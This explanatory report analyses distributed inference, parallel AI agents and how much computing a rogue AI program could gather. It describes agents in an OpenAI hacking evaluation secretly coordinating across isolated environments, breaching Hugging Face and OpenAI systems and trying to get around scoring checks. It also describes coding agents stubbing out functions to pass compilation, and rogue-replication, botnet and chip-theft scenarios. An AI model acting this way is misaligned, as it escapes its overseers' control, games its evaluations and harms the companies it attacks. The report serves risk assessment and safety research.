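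BloomBee's tests show the same conflict. Its software discards 60% of the proposals before sending them on. Even so, with 32 streams, speculation raised total output by only 12.5% in a single cluster and 1% over 500 Mbps links, and it reduced output by 21% at 250 Mbps.

### Fitting the model onto fewer machines

Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the number of machines a model needs, and so the number of messages between them. With 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights, BLOOM fits on 22 small GPUs instead of 44, which halves the network delay. Its average score on three language tests barely changed, from 70.1 to 70.3. Petals ran Llama 2 70B with 4-bit weights on three 16-gigabyte cards. At 4 bits, the 80-layer model takes about 35 gigabytes and fits on two 24-gigabyte cards, so each token needs two messages instead of eight.

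Moving the key-value cache into ordinary memory can also free enough space to use fewer GPUs. This way, BloomBee ran its 30-billion-parameter model on two GPUs instead of three. Over 20 Mbps links, the two GPUs produced 22% more tokens in total than three did.

Compressing messages saves bandwidth but doesn't reduce travel time, so it helps large batches on slow connections. At 20 Mbps, compressing messages and overlapping their transfer with computation raised BloomBee's output by 76%, but at 500 Mbps neither was worthwhile.

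Mixture-of-experts models help less with network delay than with computation. DeepSeek-v3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so each machine has less to read and compute. But the machines must still store all the parameters, and every token must pass through all the layers. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights alone fill 28 cards with 24 gigabytes each. Placing the experts of each layer on different machines would add more delay, because tokens would have to travel to them and back at every layer.

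Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, make more sense on a single computer with a lot of ordinary memory than on scattered machines. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-v3 takes up about 340 gigabytes, but the computer reads less than 20 gigabytes of it per token. With memory that supplies 100 gigabytes per second, it could generate about 5 tokens per second without any network. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would take more than 3 seconds to generate each token.

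The most effective remedy is to use a model that fits on one GPU. A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 16 gigabytes, and a card with 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth could run it at up to 60 tokens per second. The user gives up whatever a larger model could do better, but an operator with many such cards can run a separate copy on each.

The table compares the remedies for one stream of the 80-layer model. It counts only network delay, at 50 milliseconds per message, and assumes that speculation yields four tokens per pass.

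| Arrangement | Delay per token | Limit in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer split across machines | 8 seconds | 0.1 |
| Eight machines with ten layers each | 0.4 seconds | 2.5 |
| Eight machines, with speculation | 0.1 seconds | 10 |
| Two machines, 4-bit weights | 0.1 seconds | 10 |
| Two machines, 4-bit weights, with speculation | 0.025 seconds | 40 |

Computing time would lower the last figure, perhaps to between 20 and 30. That would be fast enough for a comfortable conversation, and about ten times as fast per stream as the wide-area tests of Petals and BloomBee. So a few well-chosen machines are more promising for fast answers than many small ones.

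### Which tasks can wait

Slow streams are acceptable when there is a lot of work and no single result is urgent. Chen and colleagues mention processing collections of documents, writing reports and captioning photos. Such work has a market even in data centres. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI offered a 50% discount to customers who could wait up to 24 hours for results.

A model running at 2.5 tokens per second is poorly suited to conversation because it produces roughly 110 words per minute, about half the speed at which most people read. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the user would wait more than an hour. An AI agent that needs 100,000 tokens in sequence to finish a task would take 11 hours, compared with 11 minutes at the H100 limit of 150 tokens per second.

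Tasks with long inputs and short outputs, such as sorting documents into categories, suit scattered machines better because a model can process many input tokens in one pass. The 14 Petals servers processed input at up to 179 tokens per second in large batches, over 200 times as fast as they generated text. Long inputs still need bandwidth. A home connection takes more than three and a half minutes to send the 80-layer model's intermediate results for a 100,000-token document.

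## What many copies of an AI agent achieve together

An AI agent is a model that works on a task in many steps. It uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the result of each step before taking the next. Agents working on separate tasks run independently, so their number can grow almost in proportion to the number of suitable machines. What agents achieve together usually grows more slowly than their number, and on some tasks a team does worse than a single agent.

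### Many attempts at the same task

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same task and keep any success. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
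| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 0.5% | 5% | 32% | 50% | 50% |

While k is much smaller than 1/p, ten times as many attempts give nearly ten times the chance of success. The curve flattens once k passes 1/p, so thousands of copies are useful mainly for tasks at which a single copy almost always fails. The last row shows what happens when the model can't do some of the tasks at all. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't fully independent and the real curve flattens sooner.

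Agents working in parallel can't finish a task in less time than one attempt takes. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a single agent needs 100 tries on average. A hundred agents need an average of 1.6 rounds, so they are 63 times as fast. A thousand agents nearly always succeed in the first round, which makes them 100 times as fast, the most that any number of agents can achieve. The length of one attempt limits the speed-up in the same way as the serial work in Amdahl's law.

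The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a success. A thousand attempts at p = 1% produce about 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones, and picking one at random is no better than making a single attempt. A computer can quickly check every candidate password or mathematical proof, but checking a business plan or a scientific theory may be as hard as producing it.

When right answers are rare, even a fairly accurate check can accept many wrong ones. Suppose 1% of 1,000 attempts are right, and the check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. It then accepts 10 right answers and about 10 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. If only 0.1% of attempts are right, about 91% of what it accepts is wrong, and making more attempts doesn't change that share. A majority vote among the copies works only when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.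 Otherwise, adding copies makes the vote more likely to pick a wrong answer.

### Controlled experiments with small teams

Agents can also divide a task between them or check each other's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents in an *independent* team worked alone, and software joined their answers without comparing them. A *centralised* team had an orchestrator, an agent that divided up the work and checked the results. The members of a *decentralised* team debated until they agreed, and a *hybrid* team had both an orchestrator and direct messages between members.

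The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over the models. The changes are relative to a single agent.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with many software tools | 63% | 66% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | 35% | +2% | −19% |
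| Fixing software faults | 52% | 51% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | −39% | −70% |

The finance tasks were easy to divide. One agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks in sequence and tended to search less widely.

In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the team spent much of its effort on messages.

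Independent teams did worst overall, completing 37% of tasks against 47% for single agents. Each member was allowed fewer steps than a single agent, and the system had no way to pick out the better answers. The formula for repeated attempts would predict this result when nobody checks the answers. Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17-fold, but that number estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

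#### How many agents are useful

In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralised team peaked with fewer agents, and the centralised team gained little from having more than five agents.

They attribute this to the growth in messages and turns. Across their teams, total turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. By their formula, ten agents would take 157 turns on a job that takes one agent about seven, so with a fixed budget each agent would have little left for its own work. But the formula combines different kinds of team, even though a decentralised team of three agents took more than twice as many turns as an independent team of three. It is therefore a poor guide to a group of a thousand agents, most of which might never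 talk to each other.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams of agents that built web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose. Some fall is natural when more agents share one job. The later rise means that each additional agent increased total token use by more than the existing average per agent. Token use doesn't measure speed, however, so a larger team may still finish sooner.

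#### Whether the comparisons were fair

A team of agents often uses more computing than a single agent and may do better for that reason alone. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's research system, in which several agents search in parallel. It scored 90% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test but used about 3.75 times as many tokens. Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of finding obscure facts online.

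Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps and described their token budgets as equal, but their figures for successes per token imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents, and hybrid teams nearly five times as many. Single agents probably often finished before reaching the step limit. The teams' extra computing may therefore explain some of the gain in finance, and it makes the losses in planning look even worse.

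A stricter comparison favours single agents. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested single agents and teams on questions that required combining several facts. They gave both the same number of thinking tokens (the text a model writes while working out an answer). Across three model families and five kinds of team, the single agent did as well or better, unless it had trouble using the information it was given.

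*PACE* (2026) breaks these results down by budget. With 100 thinking tokens, too few for either side to finish reasoning, teams that debated scored 7.7 percentage points higher than a single agent. The single agent was 1.2 points ahead with 500 tokens and 2.3 to 3.5 points ahead with 1,000 to 10,000. This doesn't contradict the gains on financial research, because one agent could answer *PACE*'s questions by thinking for longer, while the financial research required gathering information from many places.

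*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) also found that whether more agents help depends on the task. It compared seven ways of organising the same model, GPT-4.1, on ten sets of tasks and found both gains and losses, though it didn't isolate the effect of the number of agents.

Kim and colleagues propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time, but the evidence for this popular rule is limited. The rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in their two software tests, but each combination had only 20 tasks. The statistical term behind the rule was no longer significant when they accounted for having only six sets of tasks. The office tasks were also an exception, since a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and the best team still did slightly better.

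### Sixty-four agents rewriting one program

Larger groups of agents have worked together outside experiments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner set up about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once, and finished in 11 days. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

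The job suited a large group of agents unusually well. They could translate most files separately because they shared a guide to converting each pattern. Bun also already had a test suite with about a million checks, which didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. This gave the agents an easy way to recognise a correct result, which repeated attempts require. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections.

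Agents sharing one codebase still interfered with each other, and within two minutes they were using version-control commands that hid or deleted each other's unfinished work. The disk was too small for Sumner to give every agent its own copy of the code, so he made four copies, each shared by 16 agents, and banned the commands. Later, one agent's slow search could freeze the disk for minutes. These are examples of the contention and consistency overheads in Gunther's law, and they appeared with only 64 agents on one rented machine.

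Other problems would have come up with any number of agents. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. He spent much of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting their instructions. The finished program had 19 known new bugs, all since fixed.

The stages that were easiest to divide among agents took little of the total time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the initial translation took about two days and fixing compiler errors took about 12 hours. If more agents had done both instantly, the project would still have taken eight and a half days. Most of the remaining time went into making the tests pass on every type of computer Bun supports, and agents could do only part of that work in parallel.

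Nobody repeated the project with fewer agents, so the speed-up is unknown, but the number of tokens allows a rough guess. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, which would take one agent 80 days at an assumed 100 tokens per second. By this measure, the group was about seven times as fast as one agent. The true figure could be quite different, because a lone agent would also have spent time reading files and running tests, but might have needed fewer tokens.

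Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. The finished code is public and runs in Anthropic's products, so the method almost certainly worked. His estimate that the work would have taken three engineers a year is harder to check.

### About 1,200 agents on a message board

In July 2026 a much larger group formed without anyone intending it. For an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some found a way to exchange messages, and a group of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the most detailed outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of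 its employees and one from Redwood Research.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched these agents in separate isolated environments, and the group grew because OpenAI started new batches, not because agents obtained machines and copied themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They also ran code in an environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, but METR describes this as a tool for reaching the internet more easily.

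#### What the agents gained from coordination

The agents organised themselves quickly. More than 50 joined the board within a few hours. One of them noticed that many agents were duplicating work and began to hand out tasks, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. The agents also developed signals for claiming a task or telling others to stop.

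Working as a group let the agents do some experiments that a lone agent couldn't have done. Some agents took risks that were likely to ruin their own task so that the others could learn from the outcome. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached.

The group was less successful at its main aim, which was to find a general way to get a passing score on impossible tasks. Many of the agents had by mistake received tasks like this, similar to those in the last row of the table on repeated attempts. They didn't find a method they trusted in the period METR studied. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

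A shared mistake probably wasted much of the agents' effort. Within hours, the group worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But the agents assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the answers, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get around that check, which OpenAI had never put in place, as far as METR could establish. A thousand agents with different assumptions might have included one that simply tried the answer, but these agents read the same messages and mostly came from a few closely related models.

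After an agent reported progress against Hugging Face, hundreds of others dropped their work to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part. The board helped a useful discovery spread within hours, but it reduced the number of different ideas the agents were exploring.

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. As a result, some of their counts are approximate. The case also has no comparison group of 1,200 agents working separately, so it can't show how much more the agents achieved by working together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also describes a lot of uncertainty about how agents will interact at large scale.

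### Diminishing returns to parallel research

Adding more human researchers also brings diminishing returns, because they duplicate each other's work. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes". Their models often assume that the output of N researchers working at the same time is proportional to N^λ, where λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output. If λ is 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many researchers.

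The table shows how much output different numbers of AI researchers would produce, compared with one.

| Copies | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 178 | 32 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The size of λ is disputed and hard to determine from historical data. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a study by Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort had risen across many industries while progress per unit of effort had fallen. This could mean that new ideas are getting harder to find, or that larger numbers of researchers get in each other's way.

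In a simple model, the effect of adding researchers is hard to separate from the effect of progress getting harder. Suppose technology at level A improves at a percentage rate proportional to N^λ/A^β, where N is the number of researchers, λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If N grows by n per cent a year, technology eventually grows by λn/β per cent a year. If an industry's researchers increase by 4% a year and its technology improves by 2%, we can therefore infer only that λ/β is 0.5. A λ of 1 with a β of 2 fits the data as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.

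The two explanations lead to the same forecast for gradual growth but to different forecasts for a sudden increase. If the number of researchers rose a hundredfold overnight, research would at first go 100 times as fast with the first pair of values but only 10 times as fast with the second. A company or program that suddenly gained many copies of an AI researcher would be in this situation, which has few historical precedents.

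Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled what happens when AI systems help to build better AI systems. The result depends on elasticities, such as the exponent λ, which measure how much an output rises when an input rises by 1%. A rough calculation suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, although it seems to be getting stronger. The paper also lists measurements that AI companies could share to improve such estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that groups of AI systems may quickly run into diminishing returns, since a larger group needs proportionally more computing and energy.

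#### Why copies might do better than people

The usual reply is that λ may be higher for AI than for human researchers. People spend years learning a field, publish results months after getting them and often don't know what others are trying. Copies of one model start with the same training and can read each other's notes immediately. *From Grind to Grasp* similarly argues that when people share methods and results through writing, printing and digital networks, they repeat less work, and progress can speed up even as problems get harder.

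The two large cases give this reply some support. Every agent on the Bun project could use the same translation guide, and agents that found the message board in July joined the group's work far faster than a new employee could. But sharing didn't remove the losses. The July coordinator still complained about duplicated work, and the shared information helped spread a false assumption. Better sharing also doesn't help with tasks whose steps must be done in order.

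Using different models in a group could in principle make its members' mistakes less alike. When Kim and colleagues mixed models in 13 teams that searched the web, the centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than similar teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised teams gained 2 points, mostly because of the stronger model.

Speed is a separate advantage. If every agent works ten times as fast as a person, the group's output rises tenfold whatever the value of λ, and tasks with many sequential steps finish sooner. With λ at 0.5, ten fast agents produce about three times as much as a hundred agents working at a tenth of the speed. Agents would lose most of this advantage if their models were split across scattered machines and ran at a few tokens per second.

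## How much usable computing a rogue program could gather

An AI agent that escaped its operators' control and spread to other people's computers would mostly find hardware poorly suited to running it. In the worked example below, a million mixed machines, one in a hundred with a large graphics card, produce as much text as about 1,250 H100s in a data centre. That many H100s is less than 0.01% of the world's AI chips. The result depends heavily on how large a model the agent needs. A program that could rent or steal data-centre chips would not need the million machines.

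### What the two sides claim

*Defense Against The Super-Worms*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that hackers will soon run language models on botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Such a network could run many copies of a model with 405 billion parameters, which would help each other spread. The program would also divide its computing between improving itself and making money. The essay's evidence is that people can already split a large model across the devices in one home, and that developers have trained models over the internet. It contains no estimate of speed or memory.

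METR made a more careful case in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), which considered whether AI agents could earn money, obtain hardware and keep running in large numbers. It found no decisive barrier for sufficiently capable agents. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market for one existing kind of email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Sceptics' best-developed argument is about the amount of hardware, though they also point to the slow connections between scattered machines. Epoch AI thinks that engineers can overcome slow connections, unreliable machines and untrustworthy participants, but that internet projects are unlikely to gather as much computing as the leading developers this decade. Epoch AI was considering projects with willing contributors, and a rogue program would also have to cope with owners who want their machines back.

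The two sides are partly discussing different workloads. Slow connections seriously hinder training a leading model or running one very large model quickly, but not running thousands of separate copies. The number of copies a program could run depends mainly on how many of its machines have enough memory.

### The stock of AI chips and who owns it

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the world's AI computing at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest data centre had about 300,000, or less than 2%. To calculate H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The database covers only specialised AI chips and includes some that have been delivered but not yet installed.

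The total has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation takes six months or three. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure of 17.1 million. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of all the AI chips ever sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Growth at that rate from about 12 million H100-equivalents gives roughly 31 million by mid-2026, of which 20 to 25 million would have been running, assuming the same installation delays.

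Epoch AI now estimates that the largest known site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or around 3% of the running total. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the biggest sites are growing slightly faster than the total.

A few companies own most of the world's AI computing, though no single building holds much of it. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71% at the end of 2025, and everyone else had nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large data centres are attractive to regulators because they are easy to detect and have few owners. The same two facts make it harder for a rogue program to use much of the world's AI computing unnoticed. *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* describes a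 scenario in which a model breaks into machines with GPUs to run more copies of itself, but even it assumes that the largest data centres are heavily secured.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* guesses that only 10–30% of China's roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents are in use at a given time. The guess is based on conversations rather than measurements. The other 70–90% includes chips that are in transit or not yet installed, so a rogue program couldn't take over all of it.

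Even one per cent of the running chips would be a lot of computing, equivalent to 200,000 to 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later.

### Which machines can hold a capable model

A program that spread widely would mostly reach ordinary computers, which aren't part of these totals. In 2024 METR estimated that gaming cards provided about 10% of the world's computing for inference, but most of these cards have little memory.

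The table compares four kinds of machine with three sizes of model, with each parameter stored in 4 bits. The memory figures for the PCs are assumed typical values.

| Machine | Memory available | 8 billion parameters (4 GB) | 32 billion (16 GB) | DeepSeek-v3, 671 billion (340 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office PC | 8 GB, half of its main memory | Yes, slowly | No | No |
| Ordinary gaming PC | 8 GB on the graphics card | Yes | No | No |
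| High-end gaming PC | 24 GB on the graphics card | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI server with eight H100s | 640 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program could get a strong model without stealing one, because developers publish the parameters of *open-weight* models for anyone to download. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, was about six or seven months behind the best closed models. But the strongest open models have generally had hundreds of billions of parameters, which puts them in the last column of the table.

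An agent also needs memory for its key-value cache, which takes about 0.26 megabytes per token in Qwen3-32B. On a 24-gigabyte card, the 8 gigabytes left after loading the model can hold about 30,000 tokens, which isn't much for an agent. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's research, describes a standard workload for comparing chips in which each agent has 262,000 tokens in its cache. With Qwen3-32B, that would take 69 gigabytes. Some newer models store much less per token, and an agent can summarise old material to save space, but an agent on a gaming card could still hold far less information in its cache than one in a data centre.

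Data centres are also improving quickly at this kind of work. Epoch AI estimates that the number of agents the world's AI chips could serve grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, much faster than the chips' peak arithmetic speed. NVIDIA's GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as the older H200. These figures are calculated, and when Epoch AI checked them with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

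### A million mixed machines

Suppose a program controls a million machines, and only 1% of them, all high-end gaming PCs, can hold the 32-billion-parameter model. Each of these 10,000 PCs runs one agent, whose weights and cache fill the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory. The card must read all 24 gigabytes to generate each token, which takes 24 milliseconds at 1 TB/s and limits the agent to about 42 tokens per second. If we round this down to 40, the 10,000 agents together produce 400,000 tokens per second.

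An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for one copy of the weights and eight caches of the same size. Reading all of it at 3.35 TB/s also takes 24 milliseconds. One H100 can therefore run eight agents, each as fast as the one on the gaming PC, and 1,250 H100s can replace all 10,000 PCs.

| Share of machines that can hold the model | Copies | Total tokens per second | H100s needed for the same output |
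|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 40,000 | 125 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 400,000 | 1,250 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 2 million | 6,250 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 8 million | 25,000 |

The output is proportional to the share of machines with a suitable card, so a tenfold error in that share produces a tenfold error in the result. A share of 20% is very generous, because it assumes one machine in five has a card that costs more than many whole computers. The true share could be far below 1%, because many of the devices on the internet are routers, cameras and phones, and most of these can't run even a small language model at a useful speed.

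The size of the model matters even more. If a model with 8 billion parameters were good enough, perhaps 80% of the machines could run it. An office PC with memory that supplies 50 GB/s would have to read 4 GB of weights and a 2 GB cache for each token, so it could produce about 8 tokens per second. The program could then run 800,000 copies and produce 6.4 million tokens per second in total, 16 times as many as in the main example. But such small models are much less capable and may fail at most of the tasks that would make a rogue program dangerous.

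If the program needed a model as large as DeepSeek-v3, no single PC could run it, and a few AI servers would be more useful than all the other machines combined. If one machine in 10,000 were a server with eight H100s, the program would have 800 H100s, with nearly two-thirds of the capacity of the 10,000 gaming PCs.

#### Pooling machines to run a larger model

The super-worm essay suggests pooling machines to run a model with 405 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model needs about 200 gigabytes of memory, so 30 office PCs with 8 gigabytes each could hold one copy. A million PCs could hold about 33,000 copies, so the suggestion is feasible in terms of memory.

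Each copy would be extremely slow. Reading the weights takes the 30 machines about 4 seconds per token in total, and passing the results along adds 1.5 seconds if each message takes 50 milliseconds. At 5.5 seconds per token, an agent would need more than three days to write 50,000 tokens. If each PC had a 10% chance of leaving the network on any given day, about three of the 30 would leave every day, and the program would have to replace them.

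All 33,000 copies together would produce about 6,000 tokens per second, less than 2% of the output of the 10,000 gaming PCs. Working on several texts at once would raise the total, but if the model had the same design as Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter version, each group of PCs would have enough memory left for only about 70,000 tokens of text after loading the weights.

### What would raise the estimate

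Better small models would help a rogue program most on ordinary hardware. If a future model with 8 billion parameters could do what one with 32 billion does now, the number of suitable machines in the example would rise from 10,000 to 800,000. The same progress would also make every legitimate data centre more productive and help people who defend networks, so the program's relative position might not improve.

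Renting data-centre chips could raise the estimate faster. At the 2024 price of about $3.50 an hour, 1,250 H100s cost $38 million a year to rent. An income of $200 million a year, at the low end of what METR considered possible from fraud, would pay for about 6,500, equivalent to more than 50,000 high-end gaming PCs. The rental market is large. Epoch AI estimates that Google had the equivalent of roughly 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, and about half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business. But demand is strong, and by May 2026 rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. A rogue program would also need a seller willing to deal with it, and a cloud company can switch off a customer's machines at once.

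Stolen capacity has the same weakness but could be larger. One per cent of the largest site would be 7,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times the output of the million machines in the main example. These chips also have fast links to each other, so they could run large models at full speed or train new ones.

### What would lower it

The example assumes that every machine is available all day. If the average gaming PC is switched on and free for eight hours a day, only about 3,300 copies run at any moment, equivalent to about 420 H100s. Owners would also have reasons to notice, because a model that fills a graphics card leaves no room for a game, and a card running constantly produces heat, noise and a higher electricity bill. An agent sends little text, but each machine first has to download 16 gigabytes of weights, or 160 terabytes for 10,000 machines. Internet providers and company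 networks might notice this traffic.

If a rogue program gains g machines a day and loses a share r of those it has, the number it holds levels off at g/r. To keep a million machines, it needs 10,000 new ones every day if it loses 1% a day, and 100,000 if it loses 10%. If a security update stopped it from spreading, a 10% daily loss would remove more than half of the network within a week.

A rogue program's share of the world's computing would shrink even if it lost no hardware. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, a fixed amount of hardware falls to 38% of its original share in 12 months. This is a reason to doubt that the program could catch up with the leading developers, but not a reason to doubt that it could survive. Removing the last few hundred copies could be much harder than keeping the total small.

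With these adjustments, the total in the example ranges from about 40 H100s, if 0.1% of the machines are suitable and each is free for eight hours a day, to 25,000, if 20% are suitable and always available. Even the upper figure is about 0.1% of the AI chips now running and a quarter of what OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

That could still be enough to cause harm. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, fewer than the smallest group in the table above. But they used much stronger models than a gaming PC can run, so the number of copies alone is a poor measure of the danger.

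### Tests of whether models can replicate

All these estimates assume that the program can spread and keep itself running. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures parts of this ability. It divides replication into obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting up copies on new machines and keeping them running. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten attempts at each task. When only the hardest version of each task counted, this fell to 9 of 20. Models had particular trouble with identity checks and setting up copies that last.

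In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said that two newer models had passed more than 60% of its replication tests, compared with 5% or less for the best models in 2023. AISI still considered a real attempt unlikely to succeed. One reason is that the tests measure separate steps, while a real attempt has to complete all of them. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. A failed agent could try again, but each failure might alert someone.

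Models have become much more capable since those tests, so the 2025 results probably understate what the best ones can do now. There is little sign yet of widespread harm. In polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos, US adults were no more likely to report cyber incidents in September 2026 than in June. But people can't report an infection they haven't noticed, and a poll would also miss a program running on a company's servers.

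In the July incident, the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure but didn't copy themselves to outside machines. This is some evidence that taking over computers inside an AI company is the more plausible route. Chips there are far more useful to an agent than a home computer, and these agents were already running there.
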